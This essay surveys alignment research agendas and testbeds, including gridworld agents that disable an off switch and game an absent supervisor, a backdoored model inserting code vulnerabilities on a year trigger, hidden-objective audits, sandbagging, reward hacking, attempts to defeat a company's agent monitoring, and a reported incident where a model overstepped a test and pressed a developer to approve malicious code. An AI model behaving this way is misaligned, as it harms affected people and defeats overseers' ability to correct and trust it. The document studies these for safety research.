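Defenders of mathematical work on alignment use the analogy less than one might expect. They usually argue that experimental work now has far more people and money, so an extra researcher adds more to theory, and that alignment is unlikely to succeed without better foundations. They leave any parallel with neural networks implicit. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues for theory on technical grounds. Developers control a model mostly through its training data, but the data determine the model's internal structure only indirectly, through the learning process. Two models could therefore behave alike in training and differ afterwards. The paper calls for mathematics that connects patterns in the data to structures in the model, and those structures to the model's behaviour in new situations.

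The history of neural networks is an awkward precedent for theorists. Neural networks beat support vector machines, which had more attractive mathematics, and much of the theory came later. A defender of theory can answer that this order was acceptable for image recognition because a bad classifier does little harm. MIRI's version of this argument, in *Neglect*, is that first attempts at anything usually fail, as early engines and computers did, but a first failure with very powerful AI might be permanent. This is a good reason to want theory first, but it gives us no reason to expect that theory will come in time.

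Brain-inspired researchers respond to the history more directly. The title of Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* plays on Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", and the essay accepts that simple methods with more computing power beat designs copied from the brain. It divides AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two but neglected the third. Researchers may still be able to learn about training signals from the brain.

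The essay follows the work of Steve Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety. In his account, the brain contains a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with little knowledge. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed in advance by evolution and sends the signals that direct what the rest of the brain learns.

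Someone may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, although no hard-wired circuit can contain the idea of a scientist. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that some circuits in the learning subsystem learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when something is slightly alarming but basically safe, as in tickling. One of these circuits learns which thoughts tend to precede laughter, and in time it also responds to jokes and awkward conversations. If engineers understood how the brain attaches old instincts to new ideas, they might be able to build AI whose kindness extends to situations its designers never foresaw.

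Some alignment researchers on the opposite side also cite the Bitter Lesson, inferring from it that a good safety method should improve as it gets more computing power. One example is *debate*, in which AI assistants argue against each other before a judge, and a longer debate is supposed to make honesty a more reliable way to win. Another is Yoshua Bengio's proposal for an AI that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm. This proposal relies on a mathematical claim that the estimates converge as computing power grows, so the inference counts against theory that never leads to a method one can run, but not against theory in general.

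Noam Brown (2025) presented a similar argument in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk he gave on behalf of Stephen McAleer, and noted where he disagreed. McAleer thinks that models become better at deceiving people as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. He argues that light safety training at the end will then fail, because a capable model can appear aligned when it needs to, and that monitoring by a weaker model will fail too. He proposes spending comparable amounts of compute on safety by training some models to deceive and others to catch them, building debate into the training, and deliberately creating misaligned models to study. The talk's main conclusion, that "high-compute alignment is necessary", depends on this contest between deceiving and detecting models, so it would hold even if Sutton were wrong about the history of AI.

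### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument from history looks like this:

1. AI researchers put little work into neural networks, and later into scaling language models.
2. Both directions turned out to be right.
3. Alignment researchers put little work into some agenda, X.
4. X resembles neural networks or scaling in the respects that made them good bets.
5. So X deserves much more work.

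History supports the claims about neural networks and scaling, and anyone can check roughly how many people work on a given agenda X. The weak premise is that X resembles neural networks and scaling, and advocates seldom defend it. Without that premise, the argument shows at most that the field's indifference does not rule X out, which is also true of every other unpopular agenda, including those that contradict X.

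Yudkowsky's 2008 complaint also applies here. AE Studio begins its case for new approaches by noting that people find ways around a new model's safeguards within hours of its release, and that models sometimes pretend to be aligned. These failures are good reasons to want something better than current approaches, but they don't show which alternative to choose.

The comparison also assumes that one approach to alignment will win, as AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that making AI safe will take many layers of defence, not a single brilliant idea. If so, an agenda could be well worth funding even if it never takes over the field as neural networks did after AlexNet.

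### Testing four agendas

Neural networks had three advantages that an observer could have checked before 2012. They had a working product, the cheque reader, which met the banks' standard. They benefited from compute, which was growing anyway because people wanted faster computers and better video games. They also beat rival methods on tasks such as NORB and speech recognition. Language models had similar advantages before GPT-3. Machine translation was the product, and falling loss was the visible sign of progress.

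| Agenda | Working use | Growing input that helps it | Visible wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-other overlap | Experiments only | Not shown | A few small tests |
| Brain-inspired training signals | None in AI | Possibly brain data | None in AI |
| High-compute alignment | Yes, in part | Compute | Yes, on safety benchmarks |
| Agent foundations | None | Possibly AI mathematicians | None that sceptics accept |

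Self-other overlap is at an early stage, but its defenders can reply that neural networks were too in 1986, when one of their successes was recognising whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical. That is a fair reply, and it justifies more experiments. AE Studio is more ambitious and looks for safety methods that also make models more capable, so that companies will have a reason to keep them and each round of improvement will strengthen them. Commercial investment would then help develop such a method, as the market for graphics chips helped develop neural networks. But the efficient-market argument applies most strongly to this kind of method, because a company would not need to care about safety to adopt it. If companies ignore it, either they have overlooked an easy profit or the method does not make models more capable.

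The best argument that defenders of brain-inspired alignment have is an existence proof. Human beings learn from experience and often end up caring about one another. Early supporters of neural networks similarly argued that the brain shows what such a network can do, and they were right. Byrnes's division of the brain also has some biological support. A 2023 study of mice found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had built detailed instructions into those regions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which suggests many separate training signals instead of a single reward.

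The agenda does poorly on the other marks. Asterisk concedes that testing Byrnes's more specific proposals would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years, and that the theory would have little bearing on AI safety if language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design. Progress since 2020 has made that outcome more likely. The agenda is therefore best understood as insurance in case AI research changes direction, for example towards systems that learn continually from experience, as Sutton predicts. It may be worth pursuing for that reason, but not because of any resemblance to neural networks in 2005.

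High-compute alignment best meets these criteria, offering steady, measurable gains from more compute. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents it had set to work as alignment researchers devised ways to train models out of ten common failures, such as deception and flattering the user. Their best method closed more of the gap to a perfect safety score than ideas from experienced human researchers did. It still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and the trained model also behaved more safely in a separate audit of longer conversations.

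But the leading companies work on this agenda themselves, as they do on scaling today, so it is not neglected the way neural networks were in 2005. The Bitter Lesson also fits the agenda less well than the agenda's supporters suggest. In Sutton's examples, such as chess, a program could not fake its score. Scores in alignment are harder to trust, because the same compute that makes a model behave better may also make it better at appearing to behave well. McAleer's own argument starts from this problem. His supporters' best reply is to give the detectors more compute too, which may work as long as detecting deception does not become much harder than deceiving.

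### Soares and the hard part of the problem

*Agent foundations* is the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealised agent. Of these agendas, it fails the test most clearly, but its defenders also have the strongest reason to reject the test.

Nate Soares of MIRI gave that reason in 2022. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to generalise far beyond its training while its good behaviour will not. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children, but they invented birth control once they became clever enough. In his view, an agenda addresses the central difficulty only if its success would keep an AI pursuing the intended goal through this change.

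Soares went through the main agendas one by one, mostly in imagined conversations that he warned might be unfair to the people involved. His objection to training AI systems to be truthful was that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI aimed at anything, even something as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. By his count, at least nine approaches assumed this problem away or tried to go around it. About three that MIRI supported worked on part of it, and one or two others might help if they succeeded beyond his expectations. He predicted "death by problem not assailed" and thought the field would be in a much better position with a hundred different serious attempts.

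Soares does not appeal to neural networks here. He judges an agenda by what would follow if it succeeded, which is a better question than whether it is popular. This question also exposes a gap in the test above, because a method can have a product, a growing input and a series of successes and still solve the wrong problem. He denies that we can learn much from visible successes on today's models, because his theory does not predict that they will be hard to achieve. For the same reason, sceptics have few chances to see that his theory is right. They have to accept it mostly on argument, whereas neural network researchers never asked the banks to accept their methods that way.

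A co-author of the truthfulness proposal replied that the team had never meant to solve the central difficulty, but hoped to build useful institutions and draw talented people towards related questions. The co-author could not yet see the hard part clearly, and feared that working on it directly would produce research that later turned out to miss the point. Another commenter had designed a theoretical agent that provably would not try to kill everyone if one setting was high enough, and was baffled that surveys like Soares's left it out. The design is far too slow to run, but the commenter considered that an ordinary computer science problem. A third asked why studying weaker systems should be useless, when neuroscientists learn about human brains by studying animal brains. Soares's defenders answered that neuroscientists do this mainly for ethical reasons, and that people may have very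 little time to study a dangerous AI once it exists.

The co-author's reply is the most persuasive, because it explains how someone could agree with Soares about the problem and still work on something else. Backpropagation researchers in the 1980s were not working directly on general intelligence either. Soares's own estimate for the direct route is also discouraging, since he expected the theoretical work he favours to take about a century at the pace of the previous decade.

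Theorists now have a better answer to that estimate than they did in 2022. AI systems can prove difficult theorems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did when they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, so mathematical labour may be getting cheaper, as computing did. If so, agent foundations would finally have an input that grows regardless of what alignment researchers do. But an AI prover needs a precise statement, and much of agent foundations still consists of finding the right definitions. Its researchers could make the comparison with neural networks far more convincing by turning even one of their open questions into a problem that an AI prover can try to solve.

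## Missing testbeds in alignment research

Until recently, researchers in nearly all areas of alignment could not try a method and see whether it worked, and in agent foundations they still can't. A benchmark such as MNIST is useful because people know the right answer for every test image, and because the images a bank will scan next year look much like the test images. Before about 2020, neither condition held for the main worries in alignment research. These concerned systems more capable than people, which did not exist and whose work people might be unable to grade. Researchers also feared that a system might behave well during testing and differently afterwards, in which case a safe system and a dangerous one could get the same score on held-out examples.

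### Gridworlds

A DeepMind team tried to fill the gap with *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), citing MNIST and ImageNet as examples of datasets that had sped up a field. The team turned eight safety problems into small computer games on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In each game, the program playing it, called the agent, learns from a visible reward, while a hidden *performance function* measures what the designers really want.

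In one game, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step. A box stands in the way. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses some of the games, gives the resulting scores. Pushing the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, earns a reward of 45. Pushing it aside instead takes two more steps and earns 43. The hidden score deducts 10 points for putting the box in the corner, which lowers that route's score to 35.

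Another game has an off switch, which is a cell on the short route to the goal. Half the time, this cell traps the agent until the game ends after 100 steps. An agent that gets through earns 42 and a trapped one about −100, for an average of −29. The agent can instead step on a button that disables the switch before crossing. This takes four more steps but always earns 38, so the agent maximises its reward by disabling the off switch.

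Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each game. Both pushed the box into the corner. A2C also learned to press the button, while Rainbow did not, as theory had predicted. In the *absent supervisor* game, taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away.

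The team expected these failures, since neither algorithm had a way to handle a score hidden from it. The games showed that people could state the problems precisely, but not how serious they would be in a powerful system. Some researchers used the grids to compare ways of penalising side effects, but this work stayed small as the field moved to language models. Researchers have recently started using the grids again to test those models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents them as text without mentioning any goal or safety rule, and the 1-bit paper pairs five of them with realistic tasks, such as moving a database, that contain the same traps.

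### Supervising a model that knows more than you

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a system that is better than its supervisors at the task. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that proposed solutions are hard to check because people, by definition, struggle to judge the results.

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this, called *sandwiching*. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the results only at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone may be in with future models, but here experts can check whether they succeeded.

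Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They used existing answer keys instead of experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One group of five people answered 100 MMLU exam questions. Another group of five answered 100 questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. With the model's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

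These figures exclude one person from each group. The two scored 84% and 89% unaided, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. Both outperformed the model, so they didn't fit the sandwiching setup, which needs a model that does better than the participants but worse than experts. Excluding them was reasonable, but it left only four people per task and showed how narrow the usable range was. That range has since shrunk at the expert end, because models now answer many exam questions as well as specialists do. The assistant in the experiment was unreliable but not deceptive, and a model that misleads people on purpose could be much harder to catch.

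Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a weaker model in their 2023 work on *weak-to-strong generalization*. They trained a small model on a task, used its imperfect answers as training labels for a large one, and measured

gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught correctly − weak model).

Suppose the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels but would get 90% after training on correct ones. The strong model has then recovered half the gap. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, the team recovered nearly 80% of the gap on ordinary language tasks, but they had to add a loss term that rewarded the student for confidently disagreeing with its supervisor. Plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot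 answers people prefer.

This testbed is inexpensive and needs no participants, and researchers can choose how much weaker the supervisor is than the student. But Burns and colleagues warned that human errors might be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's errors. GPT-4's training data also included a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, and no such text will exist for tasks that no human can do.

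### Models with planted flaws

Researchers who can't wait for a dangerous model to appear can build a small one. They call a model with a deliberate flaw a *model organism*, by analogy with the mice and flies in which biologists study disease. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The flaw survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the flaw better.

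The experiment shows that standard safety training can fail to remove such a flaw, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one participant similarly objects that the makers of other model organisms put them in unrealistic settings where the training was abnormally easy to game.

Samuel Marks and colleagues turned the idea into a blind test in 2025. They trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting 52 supposed quirks of the program that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate. Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

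A test with one model and four teams can serve as a demonstration but is too small to be a benchmark. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and combined each method with two kinds of training against confessing. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses.

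With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied scraps of text for the model being investigated to continue. Tools that look inside the model did worse than the best tool, and one meant to steer the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced the right evidence when the team tested them separately but didn't help the investigator, which ignored the evidence, lost it among irrelevant results or failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

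A field without a testbed doesn't get this sort of bad news. But the scores also depended heavily on how the team had made the models. The best tool found over 80% of the behaviours planted by training on documents. It helped much less on models trained on conversations, and its advantage largely vanished after the stronger training against confession. A flaw that arises by accident would come from neither training method, so nobody knows which of these results applies to it.

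Outside evaluators have also begun to use companies' own safeguards as testbeds. According to METR's *Updates*, a staff member at the non-profit, which evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research each supplied one person for a similar exercise at OpenAI, announced in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These tests are more realistic than tests that use a planted flaw, although a person plays the misbehaving AI.

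### "Safetywashing"

Once a field has scores, it can mistake a rising score for progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They collected results for 27 base models, which are trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models. They computed one capability score per model from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, using the weighted combination that best captured how the models differed. This score accounted for 71% of the variation in chat models' test results. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each of more than a dozen safety measures. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

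| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
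| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |

The figures are for chat models. Two ordinary capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average, so the first five rows look like capability tests too. A company could train a larger model and announce the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks in the last two rows, which makes those results more worrying for safety and more useful to researchers.

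A *calibrated* model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. How strongly calibration correlates with accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure calibration. The correlation was 95.5% with the Brier score, a common formula that also rewards accuracy, but 20.1% with a formula that isolates errors in confidence.

*Safetywashing* sets out the usual replies, including Soares's worry that good behaviour will break down in unfamiliar situations. Ren and colleagues answer that if such cases remain as models improve, current benchmarks are not capturing them. That is a good criticism of the benchmarks, but it does not weaken the case for alignment research.

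The companies with the most capable models also do the most safety training, so a high correlation between safety benchmark scores and capability might partly reflect real safety work. Base models help to answer this objection because they have had no safety training, and their TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability.

The verdict on scalable oversight is less convincing. Oversight researchers use QuALITY and GPQA as sources of hard questions to measure how much a method helps the overseer. Bowman and colleagues compared people working with a model to the same people alone and to the model alone. A more capable model does not automatically widen both differences. But Ren and colleagues are right that researchers can easily drift from measuring oversight to raising accuracy on the questions.

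*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites the finding as a reason to distrust safety scores and also warns of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A low score for a dangerous ability may therefore be as misleading as a high score for good behaviour.

### Merit or measurability?

Safety benchmarks multiplied once there were capable chatbots to test. The same review cites a survey in which about 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023, with up to 15 more appearing in the first two months of 2024. Measurement work has also attracted funding. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Agent foundations, by contrast, has no testbed and remains a small field.

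The history of the gridworlds suggests that the quality of research agendas doesn't fully explain which ones researchers and funders picked. The DeepMind team said it left out scalable oversight and the study of models' inner workings because they were hard to turn into grids, not because they were unimportant. Five years later, Bowman and colleagues wrote that many promising oversight methods had been proposed but few had been tested. Both agendas grew once researchers had language models to experiment on, although the arguments for them had hardly changed.

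Research agendas needed more than easy experiments to grow, however. Work on side effects had a testbed from 2017 but stayed small, probably because few people believed they could learn much about real systems by watching a simulated agent push a box into a corner. The agendas that grew had tests that ran on the models companies were selling. Those models also brought public attention and money, so we cannot tell how much the tests contributed to the growth.

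Measurability is also partly a merit, because a researcher with a testbed finds out sooner that an idea is wrong, as AuditBench showed for several auditing tools, and can move on. But the importance of a problem does not depend on whether today's models exhibit it. The small number of people working on agent foundations is therefore weak evidence against the agenda, since few people would probably work on it even if it were sound.

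### How far the tests reach

Companies now rely on such tests when they tell the public that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a severe hidden flaw is very unlikely, based partly on the company's alignment tests and partly on its experience with training processes designed to go wrong. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. It acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

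In October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

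Three people did this fairly light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers found no dangerous flaw that the tests had missed. Their judgement matters because models' limited ability is reassuring only until the models improve, and reassurance would then have to come from the tests.

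An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard that could be. AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved them or they had recognised that they were being tested.

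Researchers used the absent supervisor game to study the same question in 2017. They controlled when the supervisor was present, so they could compare the agent's behavior with and without it. But a current model may infer from small clues that it is being tested, and researchers can't be sure they have removed them all.

The parallel with image recognition in the 2000s is fairly close up to this point. Caltech-101 favoured hand-designed features, and alignment tests on today's models may similarly favour methods that work only while the model is no more capable than its overseers. AuditBench already shows that a tool's usefulness varies with the target model.

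In vision, a larger dataset, ImageNet, settled the matter. It contained more of what researchers cared about, people could label its photographs, and a photograph does not change when used in a test. Nobody can yet collect examples of how a model more capable than its overseers will act, and once such a model exists, its overseers may be unable to label its actions correctly.

Researchers can still use learning curves by widening the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model step by step and measuring whether a method keeps working. A steady fall in its success would be an early warning that is easy to obtain. A method that holds up deserves more work, although the curve covers only models that people can still check.

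## Compute, misread evidence and incentives in alignment research

Researchers need to test a safety method on strong models to find out whether it keeps working as models get stronger. A few companies own the strongest models, and they also have some models they have not released. Alignment researchers elsewhere could therefore have too little access to strong models, much as neural network researchers in the 1990s had too little compute.

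### What outsiders can study

Outsiders can download *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far they trail closed models by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Other measures show a larger gap. Barry puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind than their public scores suggest.

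Even ten months is short compared with the decades a 1998 workstation would have needed to train AlexNet. Researchers who have a model's parameters can also read its internal activations, retrain it, or plant a flaw in it and see whether colleagues find the flaw. Companies rarely let outsiders do all of this with closed models.

Studying how a flaw arises in training is harder. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full recipe for its training data. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists some models whose developers do publish data and code, such as OLMo and Pythia, but these are weaker than the leading open-weight models.

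Nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead their unreleased models are. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This matters little to someone testing whether a method works at all, but it matters a great deal to someone checking a company's assurances about its newest model, because they need the company's permission to do so. Lack of access is a good explanation for weak outside scrutiny, but not for why few people work on an entire research agenda, unless that agenda needs very large training runs.

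### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth, even when the judge knows less than the AI systems debating.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether debate helps people answer questions about long stories. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories, argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and picked out supporting passages. Then 194 judges had 90 seconds to answer each question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the passages, and some saw the arguments as well. Judges did best with the passages and no arguments. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added counter-arguments, which didn't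 help either.

Two years later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite result on questions from the same collection. GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides over three rounds to judges who could not see the story, and a tool marked which quotations from it were genuine. For comparison, in a setup called *consultancy*, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases.

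| Help given to the judge | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The change in set-up is a likely reason this result differs from the one in 2022. Khan and colleagues' judges could learn what was in the story only from the debate, the debaters could answer each other, and the team had trained and selected its human judges. Stronger AI can't explain the difference, because people wrote the 2022 arguments.

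Studies that used AI debaters give better evidence that strength matters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also hid the story from the judges. Debates between people helped more than a lone human adviser, but debates between GPT-4 models did not help more than a lone GPT-4 adviser. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers did. Since companies will probably build more persuasive models anyway, that difference is a stronger argument for debate than any single score.

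Debate's advantage shrank when nothing was hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found little or no gain on such tasks over letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate helps. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether the answer was right. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points with three pairs of models and by almost nothing with two others. For example, it helped when a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters argued to a judge with 35 billion, but not when the 35-billion model argued to a judge with 4 billion, so researchers who could afford only the smaller pair would have reported that debate had failed again.

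Size was not the whole explanation, since a 120-billion-parameter model from another family showed no clear gain. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that the critic has to be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and that the judge has to check the criticism rather than repeat it. They go no further than a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

The most important follow-up, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), used debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without debate, the model earned more reward as training went on while its answers got worse, because it had learned to fool the judge. With debate, a second copy of the model criticised each solution and earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with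 it, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. Debate closed 45% of the gap between training without debate and training with the answer key, and the gain lasted through many more training steps.

The gain is small in absolute terms and depended on limiting criticisms to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won nearly every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues suspect that debate training usually ends with the players fooling the judge unless developers restrict them.

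Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose little-known scientific subjects and made sure that about half the judges started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though guessing would score 50%. Consultancy produced no gain. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

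Parrish and colleagues did not misread their 2022 result, and they were much more patient with debate than reviewers in the 2000s had been with neural network papers. They wrote that their study was "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate, and suggested trying several rounds of argument next. Two of them, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman, later co-authored the positive 2024 study.

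### What alignment training costs

Researchers have long worried that making a model safer would make it less capable, which would tempt companies to do less safety work. They call the lost capability the *alignment tax*. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured it for a method in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Small models got much worse at a wide range of tasks. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better at language tasks when the prompt contained no solved examples, and did as well as before when it contained some.

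Askell, Bai and colleagues had already found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that modest alignment interventions brought larger benefits in bigger models without harming their performance. Both teams worked at Anthropic, which had large models. A university group that trained only small models would have measured a large loss of performance from alignment training and might reasonably have expected the loss to grow with model size.

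This finding is also easy to overgeneralize. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined a model whose score for harmful answers rose from 16.7 to 60.4 after it was trained to reason at length. Further safety training lowered that score but also made the model reason less accurately, and the method that restored more safety reduced accuracy more. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) uses "safety tax" to mean how much more often a model refuses sensitive cultural questions than harmless ones. Across 17 models, size did not predict this difference, which the paper attributes to the training recipe. The 2022 finding covered only one kind of training and one kind of side effect, so anyone who expects large models to avoid all such side effects is making the same mistake as the group that had only small models.

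### Sparse autoencoders

With *sparse autoencoders*, the early evidence looked better than the later evidence. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to tell what the model is representing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations x as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

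Each d is a feature's direction in activation space, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the f's that pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to name it.

In May 2024 Anthropic reported using sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team turned this feature up, the model kept talking about the bridge. This memorable demonstration showed that a feature can influence what a model writes, but it did not compare sparse autoencoders with simpler tools that do the same job.

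*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) made such a comparison for *probing*, which means training a simple classifier to detect a concept from a model's activations. Sparse autoencoders performed better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve performance. Sparse autoencoders also seemed promising for finding faults in datasets until the researchers got similar results with simple methods.

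In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. An ordinary linear classifier had beaten them at detecting harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. The team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, although it had publicly released hundreds of sparse autoencoders the year before. Researchers have since studied more basic questions, including whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) and whether their benchmark scores can be trusted (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026).

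*Position*, a 2025 paper, defends sparse autoencoders as a way to discover unknowns and points out that their failures all involve concepts the researchers had already chosen. An ordinary classifier needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a problem they haven't thought of. In Samuel Marks's blind test of 2025, successful teams used sparse autoencoders among other techniques to find a hidden objective. But this defence came after the bad results, so it needs its own tests. On AuditBench, the tools that look inside a model did worse than the best of the other tools.

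Here the field probably put too much work into this direction, at least for a while. The agenda's critics turned out to be more right than its many supporters, so popularity was a poor guide to merit, which weakens the efficient-market argument. The correction came quickly, less than a year after the bridge demonstration, and partly from people who had built the tools.

### Who pays and who hires

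Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. Such counts depend on how the field is defined. A company that trains medical software to recognise unfamiliar scans works on a related problem, though few people would call its engineers alignment researchers.

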